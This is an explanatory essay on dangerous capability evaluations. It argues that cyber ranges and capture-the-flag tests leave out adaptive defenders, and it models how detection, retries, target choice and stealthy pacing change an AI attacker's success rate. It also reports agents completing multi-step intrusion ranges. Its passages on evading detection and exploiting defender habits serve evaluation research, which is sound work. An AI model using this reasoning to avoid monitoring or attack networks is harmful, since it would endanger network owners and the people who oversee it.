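# Static environments and adaptive opponents in dangerous capability evaluations

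## What dangerous capability tests measure and which opponents they leave out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are breaking into computer networks and making biological or chemical weapons, and some evaluators also test whether a system can shift people's opinions. The testers set a task that stands in for one part of the harm, such as finding the flaw in a practice server or repairing a faulty laboratory protocol, and score the result. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which concern a system's inclination to cause harm rather than its ability. They wanted both to inform decisions about training, release and security.

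AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. Governments also run them. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Outside evaluators, including research organisations such as RAND, run tests too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes how outside assessors check a developer's safety claims using methods they choose themselves.

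The results of dangerous capability tests affect how developers safeguard and release their models. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains how these frameworks work. The developer names in advance a capability it would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to build a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability and uses the result to help decide whether to add safeguards or develop the model further. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

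In most of these tests nobody notices the attacker, let alone resists.

### From a silent network to a live defender

A hypothetical office has forty computers, a mail server and a payroll database. An AI system starts on the receptionist's laptop, and its task is to reach the database.

In a static environment, the network changes only as a result of what the AI system does. The system can try a thousand passwords on the database and still get the same login page, and nobody reads the logs of its attempts. The two standard kinds of cyber test, capture the flag (CTF) tasks and cyber ranges, mostly work this way. A CTF task hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the system proves it has succeeded by finding the string. A cyber range is a larger environment that simulates a network for practising or testing attack and defence.

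A hardened environment is the same office after a careful administrator has secured it and left it unattended. Every program is up to date, staff need a code from their phones as well as a password, and five wrong guesses automatically lock an account. The lock stops further guessing, but nobody investigates what triggered it, and the AI system can take as long as it likes to look for another way in. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, in roughly this kind of environment. The machines had defences, and the agents' activity produced warning signals.

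A scripted defender reacts to an attacker by following fixed rules. For example, a program might disconnect for an hour any laptop that contacts too many other machines in a minute. This delays the attacker and may make the whole attempt fail. But the rule never changes, so an attacker that works out what triggers it can avoid triggering it from then on.

An adaptive opponent is a person or AI system that observes what is happening and changes its strategy to thwart the other side. Suppose an AI system has broken into a company's network and the administrator notices a locked account. She inspects the user's laptop, resets the passwords and moves the payroll behind a new login. When the AI system slows down to avoid attention, she starts looking for slow intruders. What the AI system learned about the network an hour ago may now be false. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez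 and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that come closer to these conditions, with AI defenders that monitor the network, harden it and respond during the attack.

The borders between these steps are somewhat blurred, since an account lock is already a small rule-based reaction. The adaptive opponent changes the meaning of a score the most. Before that step, every attempt faces the same problem, so the success rate depends on the AI system and the network. Once the administrator is responding to the attack, the rate also depends on her skill.

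### Who is missing

The opponents missing from cyber tests are the security analysts who watch for alerts and the responders who investigate and throw intruders out. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the AI system was not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticized CTF tasks because they very rarely model good monitoring, and said the first thing to check was probably whether an agent can avoid getting caught.

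A biological attacker faces a longer list of opponents, who act at different stages of an attack. DNA suppliers check what customers order and who they are, a practice known as synthesis screening. Police and intelligence services look for people who are planning an attack. Health authorities detect and contain outbreaks, which reduces the harm even after an attack has succeeded. A supplier that compares orders with a fixed list works like the account lock in the office, whereas a supplier that grows suspicious, telephones the customer and warns other suppliers is adaptive. A test that asks participants to write a plan or carry out a laboratory procedure usually involves none of these opponents.

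Persuasion differs from both because the opponents seldom need to discover anything. A political campaign is mostly public, so rival campaigners can answer it, fact-checkers can dispute it, and platforms can label it or limit its spread. A typical experiment includes none of these responses. A participant reads a text or talks with a chatbot, then reports an opinion. The experimenters also supply the audience. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but political influence still requires an audience and a place on the platforms.

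The gap extends beyond these three fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most assessments examine a model in isolation and that tests with several interacting parties are still underdeveloped.

### Capability, uplift and risk

People tend to confuse three quantities when they discuss test results. The first is capability, which is what the system can do. If the AI system reaches the payroll in six of ten attempts, that success rate measures its capability under the conditions of the test.

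Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has access to a model with a group that doesn't. If 10 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 25 of another 100 complete it with an AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A very capable system can provide no uplift if its users are already experts or have better tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term presupposes an improvement that trials do not always find.

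*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks broadly set three further conditions for uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The users must be non-experts, the help must make it possible to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the improvement must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

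Risk is the likelihood and size of harm. In a rough form,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success.

A static capability test measures only part of the middle term, the chance of success when nobody responds. It does not measure how many people would try. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, states that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model. Harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and AI may help with only some of them. Existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the outcome much more than the model does. CSIS describes the risk using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point where a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and AI adds rungs to the ladder that actor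 already has.

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring risk than a capability test does, because it compares people who have AI with people who don't. But if neither group faces an opponent, the trial shows only how much AI helps when nobody is trying to stop them. A DNA supplier that screens orders, for example, might stop both groups equally, or it might mainly stop the people who couldn't have got that far without AI.

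Decisions rest heavily on capability mostly because risk is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers most often define their cyber thresholds by capabilities, which they find easier to assess than the probability of future harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends capability thresholds, and advises that experts agree on them before the test so that they do not argue about them afterwards.

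Several of those thresholds nonetheless involve defended targets. As of January 2026, OpenAI's "High" level included automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One of Anthropic's examples was an extensive network intrusion that is hard to detect. Meta's included finding and exploiting critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". A static test cannot settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Hardening the test's targets would cover part of OpenAI's wording but not Meta's, which requires a defender who is also looking for the flaws.

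### Why evaluators chose static tests

Testers have good practical reasons to leave out human defenders. Ghanem explained that the institute often has only a short time with a new model before its release and must learn as much as it can. A computer can grade a CTF task instantly by checking whether the agent has returned the right string, so testers can run hundreds of attempts. They can also repeat the test on next month's model and attribute any difference in results to the model. A human defender makes this comparison much harder because she gains experience with each attack, so the tenth model faces a different test from the first.

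Cost is another obstacle to testing with opponents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), calls for tests with active defenders but warns that these are significantly more complex and expensive to build. Ghanem said realistic ranges are scarce because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks. Studies with human participants are also slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large uplift study can take months while models advance from week to week, and proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap benchmarks. That would save time, but if the original trials had no opponents, the estimates won't account for them either.

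According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), cheap automated tests are broad and reproducible but weak at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse.

Evaluators also had an argument that leaving opponents out of a test errs on the side of caution. If an AI system cannot rob an unguarded office, it presumably cannot rob a guarded one, so failing the easier test is evidence of low risk. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly when it says that a developer can show that risk is low by showing that a model does not remove the main obstacles to an attack.

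If a model fails a test that has no active defenders, that is fairly strong evidence that it would also fail against real ones. Such tests were enough while AI systems mostly failed them. The AI Security Institute reported that the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years before its April 2026 evaluation. A success is weaker evidence of how a model would do against defenders. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete the institute's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones. The institute could conclude that the model was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

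The argument also assumes that everyone missing from the test would have hindered the attacker. A real office has employees who open the wrong attachment or give a password to a plausible caller, so a test without them removes some of the attacker's opportunities. Erring towards alarm also has a drawback. NIST warns that inexpensive early benchmarks can suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests fail to confirm.

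### Resistance and elicitation are separate questions

Elicitation, the field's term for drawing out a system's full ability, is a separate issue from whether anyone in the test resists the system. People confuse the two because incomplete elicitation and a lack of resistance can both make a test "unrealistic", but they can push the result in opposite directions.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes tests that understate what models can do in some ways and overstate it in others. For a set of self-contained tasks that test narrow skills, the institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and used a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The institute acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, but uses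 it so that it can compare models over time. The results are therefore a lower bound on what the models can do under the tested conditions. On its cyber ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected a larger budget to bring further gains. Those ranges had no defenders, so attacks were easier than they would be on a guarded network. Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

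A developer's safety filters stand between the user and the model, while the opponents discussed here stand between the attacker and the target. Filters can also be mistaken for such opponents because a user may rephrase a refused request to get past them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that the institute's testers switch off some filters and allow access to the open internet to find out what a model can do. These changes improve elicitation but add no defender to the network under attack.

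The RAND study shows how much a result can change while the environment stays the same. In an earlier trial, people with chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours to work on a set of CTF challenges, and almost none of them solved the harder ones. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, using newer models. It solved all of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The targets were equally passive in both trials, so the whole change came from the attacking side. However, the newer models and the switch from chatbot to agent were introduced together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

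Elicitation needs more care when a test includes a live defender, because a failure could mean either that the defender stopped the AI system or that the testers gave the system too few tokens to succeed. To tell which, the testers have to run the same system with the same token budget on the undefended network.

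## How an opponent's reaction changes a measured success rate

A simple model shows roughly how much a defender could change a test result. An attacker must complete n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. In a static environment, nothing else can stop the attack, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ. If a defender has probability d of detecting the attacker and evicting it from the network at each step, the attacker must both complete the step and escape detection, which has probability p(1 − d). The whole attack then succeeds with probability (p(1 − d))ⁿ.

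The AI Security Institute's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so n = 32. Suppose the attacker has a 97% chance of completing each step (p = 0.97) and the defender has a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each step (d = 0.05). The attack's chance of success is 0.97³², or about 38%, without a defender and 0.9215³², or about 7%, with one. The defender stops about four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because the attacker has to go unnoticed at all 32 steps.

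| Steps (n) | Detection chance per step (d) | Success with no defender | Success with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 78% | 52% |
| 32 | 1% | 38% | 27% |
| 32 | 5% | 38% | 7% |
| 32 | 10% | 38% | 1% |

The share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the defender is (1 − d)ⁿ. In the main example this is 19%, whatever the value of p. A flawless attacker would therefore score 100% on the undefended network and 19% on the defended one. Once several systems approach 100% on a static test, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the institute expects this to happen in its environments that lack defences. In practice, a more skilled attacker is probably harder to detect, so d would fall as p rises and the defender would matter somewhat less than the model implies.

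### How good the step model is

Ord (2025) applied the formula pⁿ to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. This model fitted the results of 170 tasks, mostly in software, fairly well. Ord later concluded instead that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

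Zhao argues that the data cannot establish a falling failure rate. If some tasks are harder than others, the combined failure rate will appear to fall even if each task's rate is constant. Zhao also ran four experiments with two openly available models, asking each to complete either a short list of steps or one twice as long. The models did worse on the shared steps when more steps followed. The task was artificial, and much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, but the results suggest that a per-step success rate p measured on short exercises may be too high for a 32-step attack.

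The model does not require a constant p, which only makes the arithmetic easier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a different probability for each phase of an attack. The product is exact as long as each probability is the chance of success given that all earlier phases succeeded.

Retries are a more serious problem. A static test doesn't penalize them, so p includes them. Suppose a single try at a step works half the time and the attacker can try each step up to five times. The attacker then completes each step about 97% of the time, and all 32 steps about 36% of the time. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each *try*, the attacker's chance of finishing falls to about 2%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt on five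 tests outside cybersecurity, and repeated submission raised scores on all of them. On a monitored network, a few dozen wrong answers might be enough to end the attack.

### A hundred targets

Many attackers do not need a particular victim. Suppose an attacker tries 100 networks with the same defences as in the main example, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.927¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05%, so the attacker has about a 99.95% chance of getting into at least one network. On average it gets into seven, compared with 38 if nobody had been defending them. The defenders prevent most of the break-ins but barely reduce the chance that at least one occurs. The number of break-ins probably matters more for theft, but the chance of at least one matters more for an attack that would be catastrophic even once.

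That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and real networks often share defences. Suppose all 100 networks buy their monitoring from one company. There is a 19% chance that the company's software misses the attacker everywhere, in which case each attempt has a 38% chance of success. Otherwise the software blocks every attempt. The average success rate is still 7%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 99.95% to 19%. When the software does miss the attacker, about 38 attempts succeed at once. Warnings between targets also lower the chance of any success, to about 53% if the first ten targets alert the other 90 in time to stop the attack.

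Attempts by copies of the same AI system are unlikely to be independent either, because the copies share weaknesses. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs on the same tasks. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Attempts also cost money. In the model, the attacker needs fewer than three attempts per success on undefended networks and about fourteen on defended ones. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. It argues that an attack on a mass of people has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that work on one victim are not. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that mass attacks are highly visible, which alerts defenders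 and attracts rival criminals.

AI could weaken these limits by reducing the resources each attempt requires. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage done. AI increased the estimated risk through all four factors. The nine experts who supplied estimates for one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

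### Why static tests overstate the danger

Detection and eviction are the most obvious reasons an opponent's reaction changes the measured success rate. The model covers both, but it treats eviction only as the end of one attempt. A defender who catches an intruder also learns how it got in, which makes the next attempt harder.

Defenders can also repair the network during an attack. In the office with the payroll database, the administrator might reset a stolen password after the attacker has completed 20 steps, forcing it to repeat five of them. But patching a flaw doesn't always stop every attack or keep the network's services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended machines for 15 minutes. The defending agents patched the flaw in 54.3% of cases, but they patched it, kept the machine's services running and prevented every attack in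 only 15.2%. A test that counted only patches would have reported a success rate more than three times as high as one that required all three.

Deception instead makes the attacker's own successes misleading. An administrator can set up a fake payroll server that no employee has reason to open. An attacker who opens it wastes time, which lowers p, and reveals itself, which raises d. On a static network without decoys, an AI system can treat everything it finds as real.

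Attackers can respond by moving quietly, but this takes longer. Suppose caution lowers the detection chance in the main example from 5% to 2% per step but adds 16 steps. Success rises from 7% to about 9%, still far below the undefended 38%. If caution instead doubles the number of steps, success falls to 4%, which is worse than without caution. A slower attack also gives the administrator more time for routine maintenance, which may fix the vulnerability even if nobody notices the attack.

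### Why they understate it

Unlike in a test, a real attacker can choose the target. Suppose half of all networks have no detection and the other half have a 10% chance of detecting each step. The average chance of detection per step is still 5%, but an attacker who picks networks at random succeeds about 20% of the time rather than 7%. An attacker who can recognise the undefended networks succeeds 38% of the time, the same rate as if no network had defenders.

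AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a criminal or small group with limited skills who, in early 2026, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and usually moved on to an easier target when it met stronger defences. In a test on a well-defended network, this attacker would have appeared close to harmless. Weak targets are not always so easy to find. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts must find a visible sign 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest.

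An attacker can also try again after being evicted. In the main example, two more attempts raise its overall chance of success from 7% to 20%, assuming that the attacker loses no skill and the defender is no better prepared. An attacker may also wait for a good moment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that a patient attacker strikes only when the chance of success is high. The success rate of actual attacks therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences, and a test with a fixed start time leaves out the effect of patience.

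An attacker can learn from each failed attempt. If an eviction reveals what triggered the alarm and this lowers d to 2% on the second attempt, that attempt succeeds 20% of the time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in tests of the defences that protect AI agents from attack. Most of these tests use a fixed attack, and defences typically do worse when the attacker can probe them and adjust first. The survey also criticises evaluators for seldom reporting false alarms. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate activity is impractical. In a test network with no ordinary users, false alarms disrupt nobody, so the defender may be far stricter than any real one could be.

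Defenders also make mistakes. In one experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender spotted the intruder quickly but failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker did as much damage as it had with no defender present.

Tests can also understate what attackers could do for two reasons unrelated to the opponent. First, real attackers can guide an AI system or give it better tools. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, tested models on a defended network without any supporting software, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive software was enough to undo the resulting ranking. Second, attackers can spend more than the testers did. McFadyen and colleagues compared models released over about a year and found that tests with a fixed budget increasingly understate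 what the newest models can do, because newer models make better use of additional computing.

The importance of each cause depends on the attacker, so no single correction factor covers them all. For a criminal who will take any victim, the choice of target and the number of attempts probably matter more than anything a defender does at one company. For an attacker who must get into one well-guarded network, detection and eviction matter most, and a test without defenders is likely to overstate the chance of success considerably.

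### Attack and defence as a game

In the model, d is a fixed number, but with an adaptive opponent it depends on what both sides do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where the result of a decision depends on what others decide.

Suppose the attacker in the office can move fast or slowly. The administrator has time either to watch for sudden bursts of activity or to search for hidden intruders. The attacker's chances of success, invented for this example, are as follows.

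| | Administrator watches for bursts | Administrator searches for quiet intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves fast | 10% | 60% |
| Attacker moves slowly | 50% | 20% |

Neither side has a single best choice. If the administrator always watches for bursts, the attacker slows down and succeeds 50% of the time. If she then switches to searching for quiet intruders, the attacker speeds up and succeeds 60% of the time. She does better by being unpredictable. Let q be the probability that she watches for bursts on a given day. A fast attack succeeds with probability 0.10q + 0.60(1 − q), and a slow one with probability 0.50q + 0.20(1 − q). At q = 0.5, both succeed 35% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

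The same calculation for the attacker gives a 3/8 chance of moving fast and a 5/8 chance of moving slowly, which yields 35% whatever the administrator does. Neither side can improve its result by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is the game's equilibrium. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which shares its main title with the study of 15-minute contests, applies the same idea to larger networks. The defender inspects machines at random, with probabilities it chooses, and the attacker succeeds if it has used none of the machines inspected.

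Suppose a tester runs an AI system that always moves fast against two scripted defenders. It succeeds 10% of the time against one that watches for bursts of activity and 60% of the time against one that searches for quiet intruders. An ordinary administrator might be looking in the wrong place, so 10% is not an upper limit on what the system could achieve. A good administrator would hold it to 35% or less, so 60% is not a lower limit either.

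If an attacker has found its best reply to a fixed defender, its success rate is at least as high as it would be against an ideal defender with the same options. Those best replies succeed 50% and 60% of the time, while an ideal administrator with the same two options would limit the attacker to 35%. But testers rarely know whether an AI system has found its best reply, and most administrators are not ideal.

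The result also depends on what each side can see. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender commits to a design and the attacker studies it before acting. The paper calls this assumption conservative, so it is suitable for planning defences. In the office example, an administrator who has to announce a fixed routine should choose to watch for bursts and accept a 50% success rate. If she can keep each day's choice secret, the rate falls by 15 percentage points.

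Real opponents need time to find good strategies, so a single average can hide changes over time. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had 80 people defend a simulated network for 40 rounds against a program that learned by trial and error. The program chose mostly at random in the first ten rounds and rarely at random in the last ten, so the overall average combined results against two very different opponents. Automated defenders did better than the people in the second quarter of the game and slightly worse in the last quarter, although the differences were small. People were more likely to keep protecting the same part of the network after a success than after a failure, a habit that a cleverer attacker could exploit.

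Terrorism analysts debated a similar question years ago. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, from the US National Research Council, objected that event trees, which assign a fixed probability to each stage of an attack, are not enough on their own to assess the risk from intelligent adversaries. Brown and Cox illustrate the problem with an attack plan A that has a 30% chance of working and a plan B that has a 60% chance. A defender who relies on those numbers puts all her resources into stopping B. Suppose, though, that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. The defender then saves an expected 540,000 lives by concentrating on B and 576,000 by dividing her resources between the two.

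In *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell and his co-authors defended the use of probabilities while acknowledging their limits, and proposed using several methods side by side. That position seems reasonable for AI tests as well. The step model is useful for seeing which quantities matter, as long as nobody mistakes a value of d measured against one defender for a property of the AI system.

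### What a failed test is worth

In the step model, failing an undefended test is more informative than passing one. A system that succeeds 1% of the time without a defender will succeed at most 1% of the time with one. If a system succeeds 38% of the time without a defender, its success rate with one could be anywhere from 0 to 38%.

Suppose 100 AI systems take an undefended test, and 20 of them are dangerous, meaning they could break into a guarded network. All 20 pass, as do 40 of the other 80. Only one in three of the systems that passed is dangerous, but none of the 40 that failed is. If the testers' budget had been too small for five of the dangerous systems to pass, 5 of the 45 failures would be dangerous systems. How much a failed test reassures us therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to make the system succeed.

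For this reason, Anterola and colleagues want any safety threshold based on The Last Ones to specify the token budget. The number of attempts matters too. A system with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once against 100 independent targets with the same defences.

A system may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In the institute's later tests, a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts.

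Even a well-funded test with many attempts relies on the assumption that a defender never helps the attacker. Defenders often have powerful access to the network they protect. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' set-ups, a single defending agent had full control of every machine, so an attacker who captured that agent would have gained the same control. Defensive measures can also cause the harm the attacker intended. If the attacker wants to stop the office from paying its staff, an administrator who disconnects the payroll server to protect it achieves that aim.

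## What undefended and hardened cyber ranges show

The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, mostly on targets that nobody was defending. In the step model, its results estimate pⁿ, the success rate without a defender, but not d, the chance of detection at each step. They also show how fast pⁿ has risen. The best models succeeded first on the institute's CTF tasks, then on ranges with no defences, and in November 2026 on a hardened range.

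### Why CTF tasks stopped separating the strongest models

The AI Security Institute sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from those for technically minded non-experts to those for experts. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

The institute also used a suite of narrow tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend and passed nearly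 every task in the suite. Such results show that a model's horizon is longer than the suite can measure, but not how much longer. The institute could not tell whether the results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

RAND's challenges went from too hard to too easy in less than a year. In the first trial, chatbots gave participants no statistically significant uplift. In the re-test, published in June 2026, agents running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved every challenge, including those that almost none of the participants had solved. Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only occasionally, when a process froze.

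In one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. The researchers took this as a warning about companies that only partly clean up after an attack. It also means at least one recorded time was probably shorter than a fresh attempt would have needed. A live defender might have removed what the first intruder left behind.

A CTF task tests a narrow skill on a target that is certain to contain a flaw. An agent that can try many approaches at no risk will eventually find most of these flaws, and writing harder tasks only delays the point at which every strong model passes. RAND concluded that CTF tasks may be approaching that point. It added that testing only attacks leaves out the help AI gives to defenders.

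### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real intrusion usually takes dozens of steps across several machines. The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small corporate network, from surveying the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimated in April 2026 that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, although its paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14.

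Counting completed steps made it possible to distinguish between models long before any of them finished the range. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. But some steps take much longer than others. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but these made up only about 6 of the 14 hours of human work (43%), leaving more than half of the work in the last ten steps.

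In the April results, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Three of its ten attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Those seven were typically more than halfway through by step count, but not by human working time.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get this gain. Some of the gain would disappear if each extra attempt also risked detection.

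The table shows how often each model completed the institute's ranges, including the later and harder Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
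| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice on The Last Ones and the first Mythos Preview succeeded three times, which is almost no evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse. Even the rise from three to six successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

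Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the institute's paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, but the later version was the first model to complete the whole attack.

Both ranges lacked defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for raising alerts. Leaving out defensive tools raises p, because those tools block some actions outright, and leaving out defenders sets d to zero. The ranges could have scored alerts without a defender, because software can count the alerts an agent would have caused even if nobody responds to them. That count would have given at least a rough idea of how noisy the successful attacks were.

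There is some reason to think that they were noisy. XBOW, a company that sells simulated attacks, tested Mythos Preview separately. The Decoder reports that the model got worse at finding flaws when XBOW took away either the source code or access to the running system, but losing the running system hurt more, even when the flaw lay purely in the code. A model that depends on probing a running system produces activity that a monitoring team looks for. However, an attacker can often do this probing on a private copy of the software, where the victim cannot see it.

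### Zero Energy

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for suspicious activity on individual computers) and real-time incident response. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, presents results from its hardest range so far, which implements part of that plan.

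Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered sections, for corporate business, management and research. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its computers run automated endpoint protection.

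The institute left a weak route through The Last Ones for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so it could not be sure in advance that there was a way in. A success there is more impressive because the model has found a weakness that the designers and reviewers missed, but a failure is harder to interpret because there might have been nothing to find.

The models started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but they had no login details. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. The institute gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

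GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute thought that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This may be partly because each of those ranges contained an easier route, which gave models little reason to do original research.

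Zero Energy did not separate the strongest models the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, as having expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". On the main score, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and both Astra models scored 100%. Evaluators could measure partial progress on The Last Ones because its designers had laid out the steps, but a range without a planned route has no ready-made list of steps to count.

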